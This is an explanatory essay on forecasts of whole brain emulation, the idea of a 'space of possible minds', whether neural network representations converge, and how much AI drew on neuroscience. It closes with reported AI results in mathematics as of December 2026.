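The best independent check is a survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), *What are memories made of?* Between August and October 2024 they emailed researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and people who had presented at a large conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They got 312 responses, 33 from the first group and 279 from the second. They asked respondents for the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, and asked the same about a mouse and a human. The table gives the median answers beside Schons's dates.

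| Animal | Schons, optimistic | Survey, 10% | Survey, 50% | Survey, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | – | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | 2029–2034 | – | – | – |
| Mouse | 2030s | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | late 2040s | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The typical survey respondent expects a worm emulation to take longer than Schons expects a fly emulation to take, even though the fly's brain is far bigger. Definitions explain some of this difference. In the survey, an emulation counted only if its behaviour was indistinguishable from that of the particular brain it came from, so a generic mouse wouldn't count. A researcher quoted by the McGovern Institute at MIT also says there is no scientific consensus on what would be "good enough".

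The date for humans is also approximate, because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. An answer of "2125" therefore covers anything from about 2110 to the late 2130s.

Only 7% of the conference group and 12% of the memory researchers replied, and those who did may not be typical. Two of the three authors have ties to biostasis, the preservation of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, and emulation is one proposed way to revive them. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to reply. Only about a tenth of respondents gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever happening.

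Past forecasts of working brain models were usually too early, which favours the survey's dates, but forecasts about mapping were sometimes too cautious, which favours Schons. An emulation needs both a map and a model, so its date will depend on whichever takes longer.

### Sandberg's even odds by 2064

Another date that people quote, an even chance of human emulation by 2064, comes from a calculation by Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. It works like this:

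1. Pick at random how much detail an emulation needs, centred on detailed electrical models of neurons, and work out the computing power required.
2. Pick a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for the price of computing. Together these give the year when a project could afford the hardware.
3. Pick a year within the next 30 when serious work on scanning whole brains begins. Allow about ten years for scanning to succeed, give or take ten, and a much more uncertain period for learning to turn scans into models.
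4. Emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready: hardware, scanning or neuroscience.

Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. Among the runs in which emulation arrived, half had it before 2064, a quarter before 2053 and three-quarters before 2080. An earlier version, with different data on computer prices, gave 2059 instead of 2064. Sandberg says the predictions should be taken with "a great deal of salt" because most of the inputs are personal guesses. The model also assumes that brain scans can eventually be turned into working emulations, so these dates apply only if emulation is possible.

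Hardware was the last thing to arrive in 56% of the runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a reply to the earlier version, Robin Hanson objected that Sandberg had made the price of computing level off too soon. Current chip prices also make the hardware assumption look too pessimistic. At roughly $30,000 each, the 34,000 H100 chips that could hold Zanichelli and colleagues' detailed brain model cost about $1 billion, the top of Sandberg's range. If that level of detail is enough, hardware is nearly gone as a bottleneck, and the date depends mainly on scanning and neuroscience.

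Sandberg also noticed that if neuroscience is the obstacle, a breakthrough could come suddenly, after decades in which the field seemed to be making no progress. People would get plenty of warning if the obstacle were hardware, because emulated animals would work long before emulated humans did.

### Conscious machines and preserved brains

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people when someone would create a "digital mind", meaning any computer system capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 20% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital mind to be a machine-learning system. The 2050 date could therefore be right even if nobody ever emulates a brain.

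Caviola and Saad recruited partly through research groups that study digital minds, and they warn that their sample probably has too many people who find such minds plausible or important. Estimates varied depending on who was asked. The median estimate of the chance of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50% among both the digital-minds researchers and the AI experts, but only 15% among the professional forecasters, of whom there were just seven.

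*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 22 of the 46 current or former biostasis practitioners invited. On average, they gave a 62% chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive someone preserved by 2025. Fourteen expected emulation to arrive before methods that would repair the body with tiny machines or rebuild it molecule by molecule.

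The neuroscientists in the memory survey answered a similar question about whether an emulation could in theory reproduce the long-term memories of a preserved brain. Their median answer was 40%, or 62% if researchers had also recorded the living brain's activity. They considered an animal's brain preserved under ideal conditions, whereas many of the people in storage were preserved hours or days after their hearts stopped. The practitioners were thus more optimistic about a harder task. McKenzie and colleagues expected this, since people who doubt that revival will work rarely take up biostasis.

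### Programmes with deadlines

The large current programmes aim for much less than an emulation. The NIH's BRAIN CONNECTS programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, according to Schons. By 2033 it is supposed to have built the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram, but not the diagram itself. Schons thinks newer methods could produce the complete diagram in about five years, at a cost of $100 million to a few hundred million.

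Schons gives a cost for a human brain map but no separate date. Emulating a human brain by the late 2040s would require such a map before then, or at least maps of large parts of many human brains.

Stanford University has chosen to model the human brain without mapping its wiring. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that scientists there will collect data for five years to train the model, though questions remain about how useful or feasible it is. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments, each of which will add a kind of mental activity to the model. In the first round, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced.

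Researchers will record each volunteer's brain activity with two kinds of scanner, one after the other. A powerful MRI machine will track changes in blood oxygen to show where the brain is active, and sensors around the head will detect the faint magnetic fields of active neurons to show when the activity occurs.

Neither scanner can pick out individual neurons. A cubic millimetre of human cortex, roughly the smallest volume that such MRI studies usually measure, contains about 16,000 of them. The Stanford model could become very good at predicting how a brain will respond without containing anything that corresponds to a circuit. It would be a digital twin, and might make the predictions Dayan wants for psychiatry, but more of the same data would not turn it into an emulation.

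### What AI speeds up

AI that can do most human work may well arrive before nearly all of these dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power put such AI in the 2030s. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Someone who expects AI that can do most human work in 2035 and a human emulation in 2125 either thinks ninety years of help from that AI would make little difference or has never compared the two forecasts. It seems more likely that many of the neuroscientists never compared them, because the question they answered didn't mention AI.

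AI helps most with computer work, such as tracing neurons, fitting models and analysing recordings. Google's proofreading system PATHFINDER is an early example. But speeding up one stage only helps until another becomes the slowest. In Wellcome's plan for a mouse connectome, imaging with 20 microscopes takes about five years, so the project would still take that long if AI made everything else instantaneous. A hundred microscopes could finish the imaging in about a year, but adding them depends more on funding than on AI.

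Schons is sceptical that AI's gains will multiply across the whole process, because the process has dozens of steps that depend on earlier ones. Fixing, staining and expanding tissue takes as long as the chemistry requires. Much of the work also relies on skills that people have practised for years. Experiments can also show that a model needs more measurements than anyone expected, and an AI system would have to wait for those measurements, as human researchers do.

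On the other hand, a very capable AI system could choose better experiments, so researchers would need fewer of them. It might also infer from a small sample of recordings what people would otherwise have tried to measure in full.

### A year or more after very capable AI

The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates how long it would take to emulate a human brain if AI that could do nearly everything people do arrived tomorrow. It assumes that such AI would make tracing and proofreading essentially free, leaving three stages of physical work.

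| Stage | Months | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rules by which neurons respond and learn | 3–12 | Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, and researchers need two to four batches |
| Test the method on mice | 2–4 | Each scan takes weeks, and the first attempt will probably need correcting |
| Scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2–4 | Preparing the tissue takes several weeks, however many machines are available |

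The stages mostly have to happen in order, so together they would take 7 to 20 months. The author concludes that emulation would take at least about a year, and says elsewhere in the essay that it could take several.

Even the 20-month estimate assumes a great deal of equipment. With the best expansion microscopy so far, one microscope would take about 900,000 years to image a human brain. The estimate reduces this to 16,000 years by assuming that engineers combine the method with much faster microscopes, which currently aren't sharp enough to trace every neuron. Finishing in three months would require about 64,000 of these microscopes. At today's prices of $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost $11–16 billion, and factories would have to build them while the earlier stages were still going on.

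The time allowed for finding the learning rules is the least certain part. Researchers would grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in a known way, then destroy them to see what changed inside. Nobody knows how many of these measurements they would need, but a million might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion.

Simulating the molecules inside a synapse could replace many of these experiments. With current methods, a simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an experimental one, but better algorithms could reduce the cost, and AI is good at finding them. Researchers would probably still have to grow at least one batch of neurons to check the results.

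Two to four months is also very little time to test a mouse emulation, because the effects of a wrong learning rule build up slowly. The author thinks an emulation could run at up to about five times normal speed, so checking six months of a mouse's learning would take more than a month, and each correction would mean starting again. Researchers emulating a human brain would have to wait longer or accept much weaker evidence, because the interesting changes take years. A year therefore looks more like the shortest possible time than a likely one.

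Someone would also have to be willing to pay for a human emulation. The author estimates that running one would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and expects purpose-built AI to do the same intellectual work for far less. The remaining funders would be people who want to study a brain or preserve a particular person, and they may not have tens of billions of dollars.

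## The human brain as one point in the space of possible minds

How long it takes to understand or copy the human brain matters less if other designs for a mind would also work. Many people who write about AI describe the brain as one point in an enormous space of possible minds. That description can stand for several claims, some much easier to defend than others. It doesn't by itself show that artificial minds will be nothing like ours, as some of these writers conclude.

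### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Aaron Sloman introduced the phrase in a 1984 paper, "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". He considered all "behaving systems", including people, other animals and machines, and argued that many sudden breaks divide them. For example, only some systems can model other minds, and only some can put off a goal. He therefore rejected both a single line between systems with minds and those without, and a smooth scale from one to the other.

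In later work, Sloman paired the space of designs with a space of "niches", sets of requirements a design might have to meet. Many designs can succeed in different ways, so he didn't expect to find one right architecture.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, drew the space as a map in a 2008 essay, *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. All humans fit into a "tiny little dot", because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much in their basic design. Larger regions around the dot represent improved humans, what they might grow into, and every other kind of mind. Yudkowsky's main addition was a warning that the word "AI" covers too wide a range of minds to predict what "AIs" in general will do, since two AI designs could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

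In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tries to describe the space of possible minds mathematically. He treats every mind as a program, which is a string of binary digits and therefore also a whole number. To prove that there are infinitely many minds, he takes a mind whose favourite number is N, copies it, changes the copy's favourite number to N + 1, and repeats.

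In 2016, Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, described the space of possible minds using two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he now calls it foolish to draw such a plot, but still argues that the region for conscious beings extremely unlike humans would be empty. He calls this region the "void of inscrutability".

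His reason is that people learn to use words like "conscious" by living alongside others whose purposes they can recognise. If nobody could ever make sense of a thing's behaviour, the word wouldn't apply to it, and Shanahan thinks people wouldn't be missing a hidden fact. The void therefore limits only where people can sensibly use the word, and engineers might still build an inscrutable machine that is very good at chemistry.

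### Four claims in one phrase

| What "one point" can mean | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Minds of other designs are possible | One example |
| They vastly outnumber human-like minds | A way of counting designs and a definition of "human-like" |
| Engineers can build them | A method that finds a working design with the time and computing power available |
| Engineers will in fact build minds far from the human one | The probability of each kind of design getting built |

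Yampolskiy's proof gives little support even to the claim that other designs are possible. By his definition, a copy of you that prefers 8 to 7 is a different mind, even though its design is nearly the same. An animal with a very different brain than ours is much better evidence.

The usual argument that other designs outnumber ours relies on counting the possibilities. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* supposes that a designer faces at least a billion yes-or-no choices, which gives at least 2^1,000,000,000 designs. If being human-like settled only 100 of those choices, just one design in 2^100, or about one in 10^30, would be human-like. This strongly suggests that human-like minds are rare, provided that a fair share of the other combinations produce minds at all. But the comparison works only if the size of minds is limited. Without a limit, Yampolskiy's trick produces infinitely many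 human-like minds as well, and neither group clearly outnumbers the other.

Yudkowsky uses a similar count to argue against generalising about minds. He says a claim about all minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. This is a good reason for caution, but the number of chances doesn't settle whether a claim is false. The claim that every even number is divisible by two is true, even though it has infinitely many chances to be false. Someone who makes a claim about all minds has to show that something about being a mind makes it necessarily true.

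A large space of possible minds doesn't help engineers reach its distant parts. Yampolskiy describes a procedure that would eventually find every mind by checking each whole number to see whether it encodes one. But the numbers with up to 300 binary digits alone outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. No general test can tell what an arbitrary program will do, so the procedure would also need a time limit on each check. A search is easier when a high share of designs work, or when a method such as evolution or training can improve a poor design step by step.

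The claim about what engineers will build needs a different kind of evidence. The chance that developers build something far from human is the sum of the chances that they build each distant design. Counting those designs gives the number of terms in the sum but not their size. Nearly every possible string of 500 letters is gibberish, yet nearly every printed page makes sense, because writers don't choose letters at random. Developers don't choose designs at random either. They build what they know how to build, what runs on the chips they can buy and what somebody will pay for, so Sloman's niches are a better starting point for a forecast than the size of the space.

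Yudkowsky gives no probabilities in his essay. Yampolskiy lists the probability distribution of minds among the things a new field of research should study, thereby admitting that nobody has it. Yet he expects the field to highlight the "inhumanity of most possible minds" and the danger of putting such minds in charge of humanity. That danger depends on which minds people are likely to build, and we can't learn that by counting possible minds.

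He also expects projects that reverse-engineer the brain to make people realise that human intelligence is "just a single point" in the space of possible minds. Such projects could usefully show that particular features of the brain are accidents of evolution, but nobody can measure the range of possible minds by studying only the human brain.

### The octopus and the argument from hunger

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Large brains therefore evolved separately in the two lines. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in its arms. An arm cut off from the brain can still pull away from a pinch. Octopuses nevertheless learn, explore and open jars to get food, so at least one design other than the human brain can produce flexible behaviour.

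In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used the octopus to argue against the theory that each mental state is identical to a particular brain state. If a person and an octopus are both hungry but their brains are in different physical states, hunger can't be identical to either state. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that different physical systems can have the same mental state. If this is true of hunger and of thought in general, a mind doesn't have to be made of neurons.

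William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that philosophers who make this argument describe mental states loosely, counting anything that makes an animal look for food as hunger, but describe brain states in fine detail. The brain states might match too if they were described as loosely, and an octopus's hunger is probably quite unlike a person's when described in as much detail. Bechtel and Mundale also pointed out that neuroscientists routinely match brain areas across species. Much of what neuroscientists know about human vision came from studying monkeys, which would be surprising if vision worked differently in each species.

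The objection is strong for monkeys, which share a recent ancestor with us, and weaker for octopuses, which have no cortex to compare with ours. It is also less of a problem for engineers than for Putnam's argument. A loose match is good enough for human-level AI, which only has to do the same jobs. The objection is more serious for strictly human-like AI, because a machine made of different parts might have only a rough equivalent of hunger or grief.

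The octopus is also evidence that designs can't vary freely. Its eye, like ours, has a lens that focuses light on a retina, although the two eyes evolved separately. In 2003 Binyamin Hochner and colleagues found that synapses in a part of the octopus brain used for learning strengthen with activity, much as they do in the mammalian hippocampus. This similarity also seems to have evolved separately.

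### Whether networks converge

Artificial networks may converge in a similar way. A network turns each picture or sentence into an internal list of numbers called a representation. Two networks represent the world alike if things with similar lists in one also have similar lists in the other, as wolves and dogs might.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained in different ways are converging on one statistical model of reality. Among the 78 vision models it compares, those able to do more tasks also resembled each other more. The researchers then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the pictures.

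They give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation. Training also favours simple solutions, which makes unusual ones less likely.

Huh and colleagues also work out an idealised case. Imagine a world of separate events, each of which corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one word. A network learns to tell which observations tend to occur close together. At its best, the similarity it gives to observations a and b equals, up to a constant,

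log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur near each other. The pictures and the words have the same probabilities, since both stand for the same events, so a vision network and a language network would end up with the same similarities. Colours come close to this ideal. Statistics on which colours occur together in images, and language models trained on text, both give roughly the arrangement that people perceive. Most things aren't so tidy. Nobody can photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no caption contains everything in a picture.

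The measured agreement was also modest. For each of 1,024 items, the researchers listed the ten nearest neighbours in each network and calculated what share of the two lists matched. The score rose to only 0.16 out of 1, which means the lists shared between one and two neighbours out of ten on average. Chance alone would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some other measures had exaggerated the trend. Bigger networks use longer lists of numbers, and with only about a thousand items, long lists can look alike by accident. Bigger networks also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so there are more chances of a close match by accident.

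To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their captions. They recomputed the best match many times and counted only similarity above what shuffled data would usually give. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of the overall arrangement. On the measure of shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are becoming more similar in which things they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

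The question remains open, because *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove the overall trend. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ both in what they compare and in whether they use neighbours or the whole arrangement. None of the papers in this exchange disputes that better models share more neighbours.

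The philosophical part of the hypothesis has drawn more criticism. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the finding that different models arrange meanings in similar ways, but calls the Platonic reading "unmotivated". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation, and objects to inferring a single underlying reality from it.

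A simpler worry about using this evidence to predict artificial minds is that people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so two networks could agree because both learned what people find worth recording. Huh and colleagues note that AI researchers tend to aim for human-like systems. They also don't expect special-purpose systems to converge, because these can use shortcuts that have little to do with the rest of the world.

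### Comparing networks with brains

Brains are a useful check because a monkey's visual cortex didn't learn from human-written text. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that artificial networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. The world, or the task of seeing it, apparently leads networks and brains to similar solutions.

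The evidence for language is shakier. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) states that if brains and models are converging on the same representation, larger models should match brain recordings better than smaller ones, and so should models trained on more tasks or on images as well as text. Testing these predictions requires a reliable measure of how well a model matches a brain.

In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues showed that such scores can be badly misleading. They reanalysed brain scans of people reading short passages. Earlier researchers had randomly split the scans into one set for fitting their models and another for testing them, so many test scans were taken just before or after scans used for fitting. Brain activity changes slowly, so scans taken close together are similar whatever the person is reading. A trivial model based only on how close together in time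 the scans were predicted brain activity better than the language models did. With a fairer split, sentence length, sentence position and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of what the language models could predict.

Convergence of representations is evidence that two minds share concepts, but very little evidence that they share drives. Even if their representations matched perfectly and they agreed completely about which animals resemble dogs, one might want to feed those animals and the other to count them.

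### Learning from human text

Training on human text gives a more direct reason to expect human concepts. A language model learns to predict what people wrote, so it needs the distinctions that people make, including ones that exist only in human societies, such as the difference between a loan and a gift. Developers who train on such text are selecting for minds that can use our ideas, rather than sampling the space of minds evenly. The counting argument doesn't include any such rule for choosing designs.

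In *The space of minds*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says he thinks language models are still far from human minds. He describes all animal intelligence as "only a single point (or a little cloud)" in the space of possible minds, and argues that a mind's character depends most on what it was optimised for. Evolution rewarded survival, which gave animals fear, curiosity and a desire for status. Developers reward a language model for imitating text, then for completing tasks and pleasing users. Karpathy expects this to produce a mind that guesses what the task is and craves approval.

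In an interview quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Karpathy says that imitating humans means "we're starting off at a different point almost", but that developers could make models more animal-like over time. Developers could also move models further from human ways of thinking, since training mostly by trial and error on mathematical problems does less to keep a model's thinking human-like than training only on text.

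### Three hard cases

Suppose engineers emulate a person, then edit the model's hypothalamus so that the copy never feels hungry, lonely or afraid and enjoys only finding errors in software. It would still remember a human childhood and speak as the original did. Would it still occupy the same point in the space of possible minds as the human brain?

Milder changes happen to living people. Parkinson's drugs that imitate dopamine make a minority of patients gamble compulsively, but nobody thinks those patients no longer have human minds. At the other extreme, Yampolskiy counts someone who is drunk or short of sleep as temporarily a different mind. By that standard, a person's place in the space of possible minds changes within a day. The edited copy is a harder case because a small change to the program has replaced nearly everything the person cared about. Engineers who copy a brain could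 therefore, without inventing a new design, end up with a mind whose motives are far from human. But they couldn't edit freely, since removing a drive such as curiosity might also stop the copy from learning.

A language model that talks like a person is closest to us in its knowledge and conversation. The edited copy is also close to us in these ways, but the language model has a completely different history. Shanahan describes its behaviour as human-like on the surface and what lies underneath as "radically exotic". At each point in a conversation, many characters are consistent with what the model has written so far, so it doesn't play one fixed character, and a user can return to that point and get a different continuation. The model also has no body to keep alive. Shanahan argued in 2024 that simple chatbots weren't even candidates for consciousness, because nobody can share a world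 with them, but that a robot controlled by a language model could be a candidate.

Shanahan calls the octopus only moderately exotic. It can't talk, but a diver can easily share its world. He suggests that following octopuses around, touching them and offering them new objects can lead people to treat them as fellow conscious beings. A 2021 report for the British government concluded with high confidence that octopuses meet seven of its eight criteria for sentience, and a law passed the next year recognised them as sentient.

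| | Edited emulation | Language model | Octopus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Human | Largely from human text | Its own |
| Drives | Chosen by engineers | Whatever training rewarded | Food, safety, mating, exploration |
| Learning | Human, if the copy is accurate | Backpropagation | Changes in synapses |
| Material | Computer chips | Computer chips | Neurons |

No single measure of distance puts all three in a sensible order. The octopus is the furthest from us in its concepts but may well be the closest in its drives, since it eats, hides and explores for reasons any animal would share. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, makes a similar point about consciousness, whose aspects usually occur together in people but might occur separately in a machine. For example, a machine could be aware of its surroundings but incapable of suffering.

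Anyone who forecasts that artificial minds will be "far from human" therefore has to say in what respect. Developers who train a machine on human text have good reason to expect it to understand what people mean by a promise, but much less reason to expect it to feel bad about breaking one.

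## What AI built without a theory of the brain shows

Nobody had a theory of the brain when developers built today's most capable AI systems. The developers did have some ideas from studying brains, and researchers still argue about how much those ideas mattered and whether AI needs more of them.

### What AI took from brain science

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts tried to explain the nervous system by treating each neuron as a device that is either on or off. They showed that a network of such devices could do simple logic. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, the historian Matthew Cobb calls their framework "complete rubbish" because nervous systems aren't wired like that. But it gave computer scientists the artificial neuron. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb added that connections between neurons strengthen with use. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron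 learned by changing the weights of its connections when it guessed wrong. It could learn to predict whether the next hole in a punched card would be on the left or the right.

Layered vision networks also began with biology. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to simple features such as lines, and others that respond to more complex ones. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a layered network on this plan, one of the first convolutional networks, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar one to read handwritten digits.

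The designers of convolutional networks ignored part of what Hubel and Wiesel had found. In these networks, many units detect the same pattern in different parts of the picture, so they can all share one set of weights. The cells that Hubel and Wiesel studied in cats differed in shape, and each covered a patch of the visual field between 4 and 10 degrees across. The assumption that such cells are copies of one another was false, but it made the networks practical because it left far fewer weights to learn.

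Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, count reinforcement learning as the other large debt. Its central method, temporal-difference learning, has a program predict how much reward is coming and correct the prediction at every step:

error = reward now + γ × new prediction − previous prediction

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed the method, also wanted to explain how animals learn. Once an animal has learned that a light means food, it will start to respond to a sound that comes before the light, even if the sound has never come with food. The formula explains this because the light raises the prediction of reward, and that rise corrects the earlier prediction just as a reward would.

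But Sutton worked out the formula for temporal-difference learning by analysing what a learner has to do to make good predictions, not from the animal experiments. He and Barto used much the same experiments in their 1981 and 1990 papers on conditioning. Only the second paper used temporal-difference learning, which he had developed in between.

Computer science then influenced neuroscience in turn. Researchers had recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys given drops of juice. The neurons fired when juice came unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the signal that predicted the juice and paused if no juice came. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the error in the formula behaves the same way, a pattern they could recognise because computer scientists had already written it down.

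Replay is a more doubtful case. In 2015 DeepMind's program DQN learned to play Atari games by storing moments from past games and learning from them later, which kept it from being thrown off by long runs of similar moments. According to Hassabis and colleagues, the method was directly inspired by the theory that the hippocampus records events quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly. But Long-Ji Lin had used the same method, under the same name, for simulated robots by 1992, three years before the best-known paper on that theory.

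### What engineers worked out for themselves

Backpropagation, which trains nearly all of today's networks, wasn't directly based on neuroscience, as Quanta Magazine notes, and nobody has shown that brains do anything equivalent. Still, neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were among the first to see what it could do. Its benefits took decades to appear. Networks had about three layers in the 1990s and reached dozens or hundreds in the 2010s, after programmers learned to run many of the calculations at once.

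Researchers disagree about whether attention, the mechanism at the centre of today's language models, came from neuroscience. For each word, an attention mechanism works out how relevant every other word is and draws most heavily on the relevant ones. Hassabis and colleagues list it among the ideas that came from neuroscience. Murray's *The promise of NeuroAI* gives a different history. Neuroscientists proposed an attention-like mechanism in 1998 to model how parts of a scene stand out, but machine-learning researchers neglected it. In 2014 computer scientists arrived at attention again while trying to translate long sentences. Their networks had to compress each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, and long sentences didn't fit. Attention let the networks use the original words during translation.

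Those translation networks were recurrent: they took in one word at a time and fed their activity back into themselves. Brains have many such loops. In 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, which removed the loops, kept the attention and processed the whole sentence at once. It translated better after a fraction of the training. Murray concludes that a brain-like feature had been holding language networks back.

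This history is persuasive about transformers, but it doesn't show that recurrence is a bad idea in general. Murray's other example is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that updates an estimate of something's position whenever a new, imprecise measurement arrives. NASA engineers adopted it for navigating to the Moon because it is recursive. Cognitive scientists found in 1995 that it also predicts how people judge the position of their own limbs in the dark, and in 2007 neuroscientists proposed a circuit that could compute it.

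### Does AI need more neuroscience?

Like Yamakawa, Hassabis and colleagues start from the difficulty of finding a design that works among so many possible ones. They expect neuroscience to suggest new algorithms and to show which existing ones are worth more effort, since an algorithm that the brain also uses is probably a useful part of a general intelligence. They are much more interested in the brain's goals and algorithms than in its physical parts, and they write that biological plausibility is "a guide, not a strict requirement".

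Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, call neuroscience an essential driver of progress in AI. They propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave just like the real one. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. They reason that abstract thought is a recent addition to skills that animals have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, so most of the work of building general AI would go into matching animals' perception and movement. Getting from there to human-level intelligence would be a much smaller step.

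In a 2018 essay in Wired, James DiCarlo, one of their co-authors, described a race between reverse-engineering the brain and "forward engineering that ignores the brain". The essay lists things that no AI system could do at the time, including using language to communicate, writing poetry and creating mathematics.

Samuel Gershman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, replied to the NeuroAI proposal in 2024. In a passage Murray quotes, he argues that the strongest constraints on an algorithm come from "the structure of the problems that need to be solved", because engineers are paid to solve problems, not to explain brains. He would look for algorithms that engineers invent and neuroscientists later find in the brain, instead of taking inspiration from the brain. He considers such convergence a good sign that an algorithm is on the right track.

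The two sides are closer than they sound, since Gershman's convergence is nearly the same as the second benefit Hassabis and colleagues describe. They differ over where new ideas come from, and progress in the last few years supports Gershman's view. Language models learned to communicate and to create mathematics through forward engineering, though with parts that brain science had helped to suggest decades earlier. AI also reached research mathematics while robots still couldn't match a person's hands, the opposite of the order Zador and colleagues expected. They may be right that animals' skills are harder to build, but AI didn't need those skills before it could use language and do mathematics.

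Newer work makes different proposals. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) grants that existing models reason and use language in a human-like way, and proposes adding actions, compositional structure and episodic memory (memory for particular events). Engineers may well need all three, but they could arrive at them as they arrived at attention, by running into a problem that requires them. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, suggests that neuroscientists should test whether the principles behind successful AI also operate in brains.

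### Birds and aeroplanes

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig compare AI with flight in their widely used textbook. They say people learned to fly when the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. A lecture from the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines presents this comparison as the standard argument against copying biology.

The comparison with aircraft shows that a machine can do an animal's job in a different way, but it is misleading about how AI succeeded. Aircraft designers could use measurements of lift and drag to predict how a wing of a given shape would behave. AI developers have no comparable theory of intelligence, so they train a network and then find out what it can do.

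The example of aeroplanes doesn't show that AI can do without people altogether. Engineers built aeroplanes without recordings of birds, but the developers of language models, although they ignored how the brain works, relied heavily on an enormous record of what people have written.

An aeroplane can't do everything a bird does, such as land on a twig or live on seeds. "Flight" names the ability engineers wanted from birds, and people wanted it enough not to mind lacking the rest. "Intelligence" covers so many abilities that a machine can far exceed people at some and be worse than a child at others.

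### What AI can do in December 2026

Mathematics gives the clearest examples, because computers can check the results. On 4 December 2026 OpenAI released six papers in which one of its models disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any space with the same overall shape as a four-dimensional sphere can also be matched to it smoothly, without creases or corners. The model found counterexamples. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the proof checker Lean accepted the proof for one of them, which is enough to refute the conjecture.

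Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, calls the conjecture the last great problem of geometric topology. The model gave two proofs, and Lean has checked one of them. The other uses tools that Morrison helped invent as a research mathematician. Morrison has started a project to check that proof too, and invites readers to use their own AIs to help.

Another example is closer to a long programming job. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long, and mathematicians had been working for years on a version that a computer could check line by line. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, produced the first complete version in 11 days.

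Progress has also been fast. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, though it had found a lesser result. By late November Levent Alpöge had found a proof with Claude, and the Lean community had certified it.

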